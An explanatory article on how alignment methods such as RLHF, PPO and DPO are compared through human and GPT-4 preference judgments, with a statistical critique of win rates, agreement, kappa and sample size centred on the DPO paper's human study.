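# Human preference evaluation and automated judging as evidence that an alignment method is better

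## What does it mean to say that one alignment method is better than another?

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make a language model's answers fit what people want. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, but a model that does this well may still ignore instructions, make up facts or produce abuse. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for correcting this. A paper that introduces one usually reports a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, choose the new method's answer over a rival's. How strongly a win rate supports the paper's claim depends on who the judges were, which answers they compared, and what the claim is.

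### How the main methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People write good answers to sample prompts (the text a user gives the model), and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. Most other methods start from a model already trained this way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplements supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with human comparisons of model answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher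 with the reward model. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from the SFT model, because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that, under a standard assumption about how preferences arise, one can express the reward through the language model itself: an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

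$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. PPO and DPO optimize the same objective in different ways, so finding out which gives better answers in practice requires experiments.

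### Comparing answers that have no answer key

Programs can easily mark multiple-choice tests, but tests with an answer key miss much of what alignment changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note that standard knowledge benchmarks could not effectively separate aligned chat models from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the aligned ones. Open-ended tasks are harder to mark automatically. One of the 80 tasks they wrote for their benchmark, MT-Bench, is a travel post about Hawaii. Many different posts would be good, and a good one may share few words with any reference answer, so older metrics that count overlapping words fail.

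In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt, one from the new method and one from a baseline, and chooses the better one. The baseline may be an older model, a rival method's model or a text written by a person. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the new method wins, and it depends on how the evaluator counts ties. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 62.5% if the evaluator drops the ties and 60% if each counts as half a win. A fixed baseline lets researchers place several methods on one scale. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues measured every method against the OpenAI model Davinci003, and PPO raised the win rate of their SFT model from 44% to 55%.

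Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and in 2023 researchers began using GPT-4 in place of human raters. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 66% of the time. They estimated that their simulated raters cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts when neither called a tie, compared with 81% between the experts. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 for their main win rates on summaries and dialogue, and ran a human study to justify the choice. Results like these made GPT-4 look like an acceptable substitute for a human rater.

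The agreement rate in these studies is the share of comparisons on which two judges, human or automated, choose the same answer. It is easy to understand and easy to overrate, because two judges will often agree by luck. Suppose a rater and an automated judge each go through the same 100 comparisons:

| | Judge picks new method | Judge picks baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater picks new method | 55 | 15 | 70 |
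| Rater picks baseline | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 15 = 70 comparisons, an agreement rate of 70%. But each of them picks the new method 70% of the time, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

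$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. An automated judge that always picked the new method would also agree with this rater on 70 comparisons, but its kappa would be 0.

Two 2026 studies tested whether much newer models can stand in for people as judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and 85% agreement on two evenly split options would give a kappa of 0.70, so the handling of ties probably explains a good part of the gap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges, including Claude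 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, 4,000 comparisons on which users of the public website Chatbot Arena had voted. The median kappa was 0.22. Each comparison had only one user's vote, which is noisy, so even an excellent judge would have fallen well short of 1. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the users' votes less closely than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a stronger model does not necessarily match people more closely.

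### The quantity that a win rate estimates

Behind every reported win rate there is a quantity that the study tries to estimate from a sample. It is the probability that a person from a named population prefers the new method's answer to the baseline's, when the prompt comes from a named distribution. In symbols:

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{base}(x)}\; \big[\Pr(\text{a person from } G \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

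Suppose we draw a prompt x from the distribution D, one answer from each method's model, and a person from the population G, then ask which answer that person prefers. W is the long-run share of these comparisons that the new method wins. The answers vary even for the same prompt, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and it can strongly affect the result. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO's advantage over the underlying model could vanish at high temperatures.

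Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a reason to put the win rate at the centre. They prove that, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, only a win rate meets two conditions for a score based on preference data alone. First, with a single prompt and one fixed answer from each side, the score must rise as the probability of preferring the new answer rises. Second, the score must weight each prompt and each answer by how often it occurs. The researcher still has to choose whose preferences to collect and on which prompts.

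W is also an average, so very different situations can produce the same value. A value of 60% may mean that everyone prefers the new method slightly more often than not, or that 60% of people always prefer it and the other 40% never do.

### What happens when the population, the prompts or the baseline change

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk with pairs of models, drawn from a set of 28, and choose between them. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first. Among Americans over 55, it ranked fifth and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. Which of these two models is "better" therefore depends on the age of the people asked. A model's rank differed by 2.8 places on average across age groups, about twice as much as across ethnic or political groups.

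Different raters can produce similar results. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. But both groups came through the same hiring companies, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model fits the preferences of a particular set of people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who worked to OpenAI's instructions.

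An automated judge changes the population more drastically, since one model with one set of instructions replaces all the people. Han and Kim ranked nine systems by the verdicts of each of five judges and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The choice of prompts matters as much. On MT-Bench, the open model Vicuna-13B had an average win rate of 47.5% on humanities questions and 18.0% on mathematics, so its overall score depends heavily on how many mathematics questions the benchmark contains. Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO model to summarise Reddit posts, and the GPT-4 judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, but only 36% of the time on news articles. Each dataset has its own reference summaries, so the baseline changed along with the prompts, and we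 can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop. PPO's win rate also fell, from 57% to 26%, so DPO remained ahead on both datasets.

InstructGPT's results show how the baseline affects a win rate. Raters preferred its largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure dropped to 71%, although InstructGPT itself had not changed. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on one benchmark and found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest and weakest models made poor baselines. This is plausible, since if nearly every model loses to the baseline, it is hard to tell from the losses which of them is better.

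Win rates against a shared baseline also do not establish how two methods would compare head to head. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57% against the same reference summaries, but predicting how often DPO would beat PPO requires assuming that each method has a single fixed strength. Under that assumption, the odds of DPO beating PPO are 61/39 divided by 57/43, so DPO should win about 54% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50% and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The assumption predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. The discrepancy is small, but many of the leads that papers report are also small.

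### Three claims that rest on one number

Authors and readers often take a single win rate as support for three claims that need different evidence: that the two models differ, that one method beats the other, and that the winning method makes models better aligned.

The claim that two models differ is about two finished products. A win rate supports that claim directly if it is far enough from 50% and based on enough prompts and raters. InstructGPT's win rate was 85%, with a margin of error of 3 points, and a lead that large can't plausibly be due to luck in the choice of comparisons.

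A claim that one method is better than another is about procedures, and the same procedure can produce many different models. Training uses random numbers, for instance to order the data, and different numbers give a different model. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained models with one method for labelling words in text many thousands of times, changing only the random numbers, and compared pairs of these models as if they came from two rival methods. Across seven tasks, the test found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, when a sound test should have found one in about 5%. These were small networks of an older kind, and the size of the effect may well be different for today's language models, but a significance test on two models still covers only those two models.

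Other choices can also favour one side. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model on dialogue and found no setting at which it did better than the base model, which had no alignment training. One such model's poor result is weak evidence about PPO in general, and they used another technique as a rough stand-in for it. Even a careful comparison may hold only for the model size at which it was run. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models from one family on the same data and changed only the method. SimPO, a variant of DPO, came last of five methods on school mathematics problems at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. At the smaller size, none of the DPO variants Li tested was significantly better than the original. Li measured correct answers, not preferences, so the result doesn't transfer directly to win rates, but a paper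 that tests one model size can't rule out a similar reversal.

Whether a method makes models better aligned also depends on what "aligned" means. Ouyang and colleagues take it to mean helpful, honest and harmless. They used preference ratings as their main measure of helpfulness and ran separate tests for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 and was less toxic when instructed to be respectful, but it was no less biased. In the toxicity test, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred by raters, possibly because its answers were very short or broken.

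A single preference score can hide such differences. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one judgment. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) scored four methods on separate qualities, and no method led on all of them. DPO and another method, KTO, did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO on safety, and PPO on being both brief and proactive. On those results, whether DPO or PPO aligns a model better depends on which qualities one cares about most.

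## What did the human study in the DPO paper show?

Rafailov and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge by having it and human raters compare the same pairs of summaries. The human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, which is the paper's only human evidence that DPO beats PPO.

### How the study worked

The summaries came from models trained on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The raters were 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, where the paper's authors also worked. Most were computer scientists. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of summaries in an online survey. One finished too late for the analysis, which left 600 judgments from 24 people.

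One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, where the model always picks its most probable next word. The other came from DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at temperature 0.25, or PPO at temperature 1. Rafailov and colleagues chose these three because they expected one to be strong, one middling and one poor. This was sensible, since a judge that can spot a terrible summary may still fail to tell two good ones apart.

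Two raters judged each of the 150 DPO pairs and the 100 pairs with PPO at temperature 1. Each of the 125 SFT pairs got only one rater because there were too few volunteers. Raters could answer that they couldn't tell which summary was better, but they chose this only about 1% of the time, and the analysis excludes those answers.

Fewer than 24 people supplied the judgments behind the 58%. The late volunteer's 25 missing judgments were all from the DPO comparison, which suggests that each volunteer judged only one of the three comparisons. If so, 12 people were meant to supply the 300 DPO judgments, 25 each, and 11 of them did.

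### The two GPT-4 prompts

GPT-4 saw the post and both summaries, in random order. It had to write a one-sentence comparison and then name its choice. Rafailov and colleagues tried two versions of the question:

- The simple prompt asked which summary did a better job of covering the post's most important points.
- The concise prompt asked the same thing, but added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details and that "A good summary is both precise and concise."

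The DPO paper tried the concise prompt because GPT-4, under the simple one, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The volunteers' survey used the simple prompt's question, so the concise prompt gave GPT-4 an instruction that no rater had seen. The extra wording is best understood as a correction for GPT-4's bias toward length.

### The results

All the win rates below are against PPO at temperature 0.

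| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate with raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate with GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate with GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Raters' agreement with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |
| GPT-4's agreement with raters, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4's agreement with raters, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |

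Rafailov and colleagues considered GPT-4 a reasonable proxy for people because it agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. They used the concise prompt for the paper's main results on summaries because it gave win rates that were generally closer to the raters'. They also published the simple prompt's figures, although their own method lost under that prompt.

### How strong is the evidence that DPO beat PPO?

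The 272 judgments are not independent, because most pairs had two raters and each rater judged about 25 pairs. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval around 58% of about 52% to 64%, which just excludes an even split, but the correct interval is wider. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that people similar to these volunteers prefer this DPO model's summaries to this PPO model's.

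The SFT result is weaker still. Raters chose the SFT model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, and the same simple calculation gives an interval of about 34% to 52%, so PPO may not have improved on its starting point at all. GPT-4 favored PPO much more clearly, choosing its summaries 68% of the time under the concise prompt and 73% under the simple one.

All six of GPT-4's win rates in the table are lower than the raters', so GPT-4 favoured PPO at temperature 0 more than the raters did, whatever the opponent. This may be because it prefers longer summaries, though the table can't confirm that. The error is reassuring for the paper's central claim because it worked against DPO. But it also means that GPT-4's win rates can't be read as estimates of the raters', even under the better prompt, which gave win rates 4 points too low for DPO and 11 points too low for SFT.

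### Why the prompt with higher agreement picked the wrong winner

On the DPO pairs, judgments made with the simple prompt matched the raters' judgments more often than those made with the concise prompt, 70% against 67%. But PPO won more of these comparisons under the simple prompt, while DPO won more under the concise prompt and among the raters.

This can happen because every error by the judge lowers its agreement rate, while errors in opposite directions cancel out in its win rate. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on 30% of judgments. GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 11 points below the raters', so the rater must have chosen DPO and GPT-4 chosen PPO in about 20.5% of judgments, and the reverse in only about 9.5%. Under the concise prompt they disagreed slightly more often, on 33% of judgments, but the disagreements were more evenly split, at about 18.5% and 14.5%, so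 the win rates differed by only about 4 points.

With a sample this small, a 47% win rate for DPO is compatible with an even split, so the result from the simple prompt did not show that PPO was better. But when judgments made with that prompt differed from the raters', they went against DPO about twice as often as in its favour, and chance doesn't easily explain that imbalance.

### What the agreement rates are worth

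GPT-4 met the paper's standard of agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other, but that standard was low because people agreed on only 65% of the DPO pairs. Two raters who each picked DPO 58% of the time would agree on about 51% of pairs by chance, so 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.28. By the same calculation, GPT-4's kappa with the raters was about 0.41 under the simple prompt and 0.33 under the concise one.

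The 65% agreement rate between human raters was also imprecise. With one volunteer missing, only about 125 DPO pairs had two ratings, so the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 73%. GPT-4's agreement rates with the raters, 67% and 70%, fall within that interval. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study that collected human preferences on TL;DR, found a rate that also falls within it. Its labellers agreed with each other about 71% of the time on summaries from one of its supervised models. The Stanford volunteers may have been somewhat less consistent than OpenAI's labellers, their pairs may have been harder to judge, or the difference may be due to chance.

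The agreement rates for PPO at temperature 1 are much higher, at 85% and above, mostly because the comparison was lopsided. Raters rejected these summaries 83% of the time, so a program that always chose PPO at temperature 0 would have agreed with them on 83% of judgments. GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% or 86%. The comparison did show that GPT-4 could recognise bad summaries, but the paper's main claim concerns two good methods, and only the DPO column covers that kind of comparison.

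### How much depended on the choice of prompt

Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt after comparing both prompts with these ratings. They had a good reason to try it, and with only two candidates there was little risk of picking one that matched the ratings by chance. But because the ratings helped select the prompt, they were not an independent test of it. Such a test would have required a second batch of ratings, collected after the choice.

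The choice of prompt mattered because switching it moved DPO's win rate by 7 points. DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was only 4 points higher than PPO's, and GPT-4 judged those comparisons with the concise prompt. The simple prompt might have narrowed that lead or reversed it. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's win rates depend on the prompt and suggest that future work look for the best way to elicit good judgments from automated systems.

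Later work suggests that a judge's scores can change even when the prompts ask for the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded established judge prompts in four ways each, meaning to preserve their meaning. They had five models, including GPT-4o, score the same answers with all five versions of each prompt. When a model repeated one prompt unchanged, its scores agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the reworded versions, the average kappa fell to 0.40, while human annotators using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. In some settings, the rewording reversed the ranking of the models under test. These judges scored single answers instead of choosing between two, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the DPO study. But if harmless rewording can change a ranking, a result from one or two prompts may not hold with others.

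Nobody can now run that check on the original judge through OpenAI's public service. Rafailov and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, a fixed version of GPT-4, and OpenAI's list of retiring models, *Deprecations*, gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. Researchers can still give new prompts to a newer model, but that would test a different judge.

### The results that no rater checked

The volunteers compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with one another. They never compared them with human-written summaries, although the paper's main results on summaries are based on that comparison. They also saw no summaries of news articles and no dialogue, the subject of the paper's other large experiment.

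In the dialogue experiment, GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the reply that people had preferred in a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred ones in GPT-4's judgment. The prompt asked which response was more helpful and didn't mention length. Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4 favoured long summaries and had corrected for it, but they made no such correction for dialogue, where they had no human ratings that could have revealed the same problem.

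*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024), which shares three authors with the DPO paper, found that DPO models trained on the same two datasets wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, this could have inflated DPO's dialogue results. But the study also trained a version of DPO with a penalty on length. On dialogue, this version wrote shorter answers and did about as well as ordinary DPO, or slightly better, when judged by GPT-4. So length probably doesn't explain all of DPO's success on dialogue, though this comparison also relied on GPT-4 rather than human raters.

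At least one of GPT-4's errors counted against DPO. In an exchange in the paper's appendix, a user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model correctly answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's reply is "11". GPT-4 chose the dataset's reply and called it accurate, a mistake that Rafailov and colleagues point out themselves. A set of human ratings on dialogue could have shown how often such mistakes happen, which a single example can't.

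### How later papers used the study

Other researchers soon relied on the study for more than it had shown. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare summaries, citing the DPO paper as evidence that its judgments "strongly correlate" with human ones. A kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 on the closest comparison is not a strong correlation. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reused the dialogue prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues had never checked against human raters. It had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which deals with a preference for whichever answer comes first but not with a preference for longer answers.

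*KTO* (2024), which introduced a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of pairs, also included a human evaluation. Raters preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 73% of the time, and preferred DPO's to the dataset's 62% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65% and 60%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters on 66% to 69% of judgments, about as often as in the DPO study, but its win rates were again not close to the human ones.

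Researchers still defend automated judges by showing that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human with machine-made training data using an automated judge, whose prompt for summaries opens with the wording of DPO's concise prompt. To validate the judge, two of the authors labelled 50 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.21, and the judge agreed with one of them on 78% and the other on 66%. With only 50 pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is compatible with two people choosing at random, and matching it is weak evidence for a judge.

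Later human ratings point the other way, favoring PPO's answers over DPO's. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) had two raters compare each method's answers with those of a strong language model, on 200 items per task. PPO won 63.7% of the time on summaries and DPO won 60.5%; on dialogue, PPO won 67.9% and DPO won 64.7%. Gaps of about 3 points on 200 items could easily be chance, and these were different models from the ones the Stanford volunteers judged.

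## What must a human study show before a method counts as better?

The Stanford volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, while later raters slightly preferred PPO's. Neither result is much evidence that one method is better until researchers have ruled out chance and other differences between the models.

### What the two models must have in common

A model's answers depend on its alignment method, but also on the model it started from, the training data, the training settings and the sampling method. If the two models being compared differ in any of these other factors, that difference may explain why one won.

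The summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues did well on the first two requirements. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human preferences, although PPO also used extra prompts without preference labels. The dialogue experiment did worse. DPO started from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the PPO model was a public one that other people had trained and that, judging by its name, had about 6 billion parameters.

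How training is divided into stages can decide a comparison. ORPO, a variant of DPO, combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline's. After adjustment for answer length, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons, while DPO, which had a separate SFT stage first, won 23.4%. ORPO won 24.1% when it also had a separate SFT stage and its own training dropped the imitation term, so the original gap of almost 9 points came from the training stages.

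A shared starting model can still favour one method. In a safety experiment, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* started with a model trained on general instructions. An automated classifier rated 99.5% of PPO's answers safe and only 55.4% of DPO's. After extra SFT on safe answers from the preference data, these figures rose to 99.6% and 71.8%. The gap shrank from 44 points to 28 because DPO is more sensitive to a mismatch between its starting model and its preference data. A study therefore needs to test more than one starting model to show that a method is better in general.

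Tuning is harder to equalise. Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and DPO's β. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with many combinations of these two settings and rated the results with an automated judge. Among 16 combinations, the best would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, while DPO would beat the SFT model it started from in only 73.3%. The worst combinations did worse than that SFT model. Each combination had only one training run, so luck may account for part of the spread, but a careless choice of settings can clearly outweigh the method's gain.

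Using a rival method's published settings is no substitute for tuning it, because the best settings can change with the dataset. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the settings that Mahadik and colleagues found best on one preference dataset were the worst of the nine they tried on another. Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each method, on the same data, and choosing among them by the same criterion. DPO's own loss on held-out data is a poor criterion. For the smallest model, choosing by it gave the worst settings for chat. Short trial runs work better. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

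Rafailov and colleagues say they barely tuned β, so their summarisation results may understate DPO's performance. But a fair comparison also depends on how well the rival method was tuned, because too little tuning can hurt the rival more than the new method.

Sampling temperature is also a setting, though it applies after training. High temperatures hurt PPO's summaries much more than DPO's, so a comparison at a single high temperature would have favored DPO.

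Whether a study must control for answer length depends on its claim. If people prefer a method's answers because they are longer, they still prefer its answers. But a claim that the content is better requires comparing answers of equal length or adjusting statistically for length. In the experiment with separate SFT stages, DPO scored 20.0% to ORPO's 17.8% before the length adjustment and 23.4% to ORPO's 24.1% after it. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, but reporting only one of the two comparisons could have made either method look better.

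The test prompts must be new to both models, and a broad claim also needs prompts of a kind neither was trained on. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5-nano compared its summaries with reference summaries. On Reddit posts, KTO won 81% of comparisons and GRPO, a relative of PPO, won 63%. On news articles, GRPO won 59% and KTO won 51%. Both methods were compared with the same references on each dataset, so a change of baseline can't explain the reversal. The judge might explain it, because Karouzos and colleagues checked its judgments against people's only on a question-answering task.

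### Did the claimed gaps survive fairer reruns?

PPO is easy to run badly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* started from a basic version of PPO and made three changes: it rescaled the training signal, used larger batches of data, and slowly updated the reference model toward the model being trained. The SFT model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts, while basic PPO solved only 18.0%. As the three changes were added one after another, PPO solved 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. Anyone who compared a new method with the basic version would have concluded that PPO makes models worse.

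The same paper compared the tuned PPO with DPO on the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues had used. GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the two tied in 28%. A separate reward model scored the basic PPO at 0.706 on this dataset, close to the tuned PPO's 0.718 and above DPO's 0.611, so tuning explains little of PPO's lead.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets it was trained on. Pairing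 a new method with a better dataset can easily produce a larger gap than the one between DPO and PPO.

Many later papers claim to improve on DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods of this family, including DPO, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Tuning sometimes had a large effect. A method called ASFT originally had no β, and when they added one and tuned it, its win rate on Reddit summaries rose from about 44% to 87%. The other seven methods scored between 90% and 93%.

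On harder, more varied prompts, one difference remained, between two groups of methods. Four methods, including DPO, learn from the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, while the other four raise or lower each answer's score separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first group won 19% to 22% of comparisons on the ArenaHard benchmark, and the second group won 14% to 17%. Within the first group, the methods' margins of error overlapped. The evidence therefore supports a difference between the two groups, but not most claims that a particular method beats DPO.

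Li's finding that no variant significantly beat DPO on school mathematics is weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li ran each of the 19 variants with its published default settings, which may have suited some of them badly. Li also ran each method only five times, and scores typically varied by about 2 points between runs of the same method. A variant therefore needed a true lead of roughly 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the significance test, which Li had made stricter to allow for the number of variants. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may therefore be real, even though it was not significant.

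*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, which Li describes as covering 17 algorithms and 3,500 training runs at a single model size.

These reruns give good reason to distrust a new method's lead over a rival when the new method's inventors ran both. But the reruns relied mainly on automated judges, reward models and tests with answer keys, so they don't establish which method's answers people would prefer.

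### How many comparisons does a win rate need?

Even when the models are comparable in every other respect, the lead must be too large for luck to explain. Researchers usually call a win rate significant if a result at least that far from 50%, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time if the two models were equally good. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant lead when a real one exists, and 80% is a common target.

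For a true win rate p, the number of independent comparisons needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{0.25} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

Here z_α is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power (this β is unrelated to DPO's). As p approaches 50%, the numerator hardly changes while the denominator shrinks with the square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

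| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 58% | 305 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 54% | 1,225 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The 54% row is relevant to the DPO paper, whose results against human-written summaries imply that DPO would beat PPO about 54% of the time. Confirming a lead that small would have taken more than four times as many human judgments as the study collected, even if all the judgments had been independent.

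Small studies are common, and Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the most typical design for human rating studies in language research has too little power to detect the small differences researchers often study.

Low power hides real leads and exaggerates the ones that researchers find. With 200 comparisons, a win rate must reach about 57% to be significant. If the true rate is 52%, the study has less than a 10% chance of a significant result, and any significant lead it finds for the better method will be at least 7 points, when the true lead is 2. If journals and authors favour significant results, published leads will be too large on average, even if everyone reports their data honestly.

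### Why 272 judgments were worth about 217

The formula assumes independent comparisons. Two verdicts on the same pair of summaries are not independent, because raters will usually agree when one summary is clearly better. The second verdict then adds less information than a verdict on a new pair would.

The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which repeated judgments inflate the variance of a win rate:

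$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of judgments per pair and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same pair. A second judgment of a pair is as informative as a judgment of a new pair when ρ = 0, and adds nothing when ρ = 1. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

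For two-way choices, the correlation equals kappa, which was about 0.28 between raters in the DPO study. Without the missing volunteer's judgments and the ties, about 122 of the 150 pairs had two judgments and 28 had one. Because the number of judgments per pair varies, m is its average taken over judgments rather than over pairs, or about 1.9. The design effect is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 1.25, so the 272 judgments are equivalent to about 217 independent ones. The 95% interval around DPO's 58% widens from 52–64% to about 51–65%. With an effective sample of 217, a study would detect a true win rate of 58% only about two times in three.

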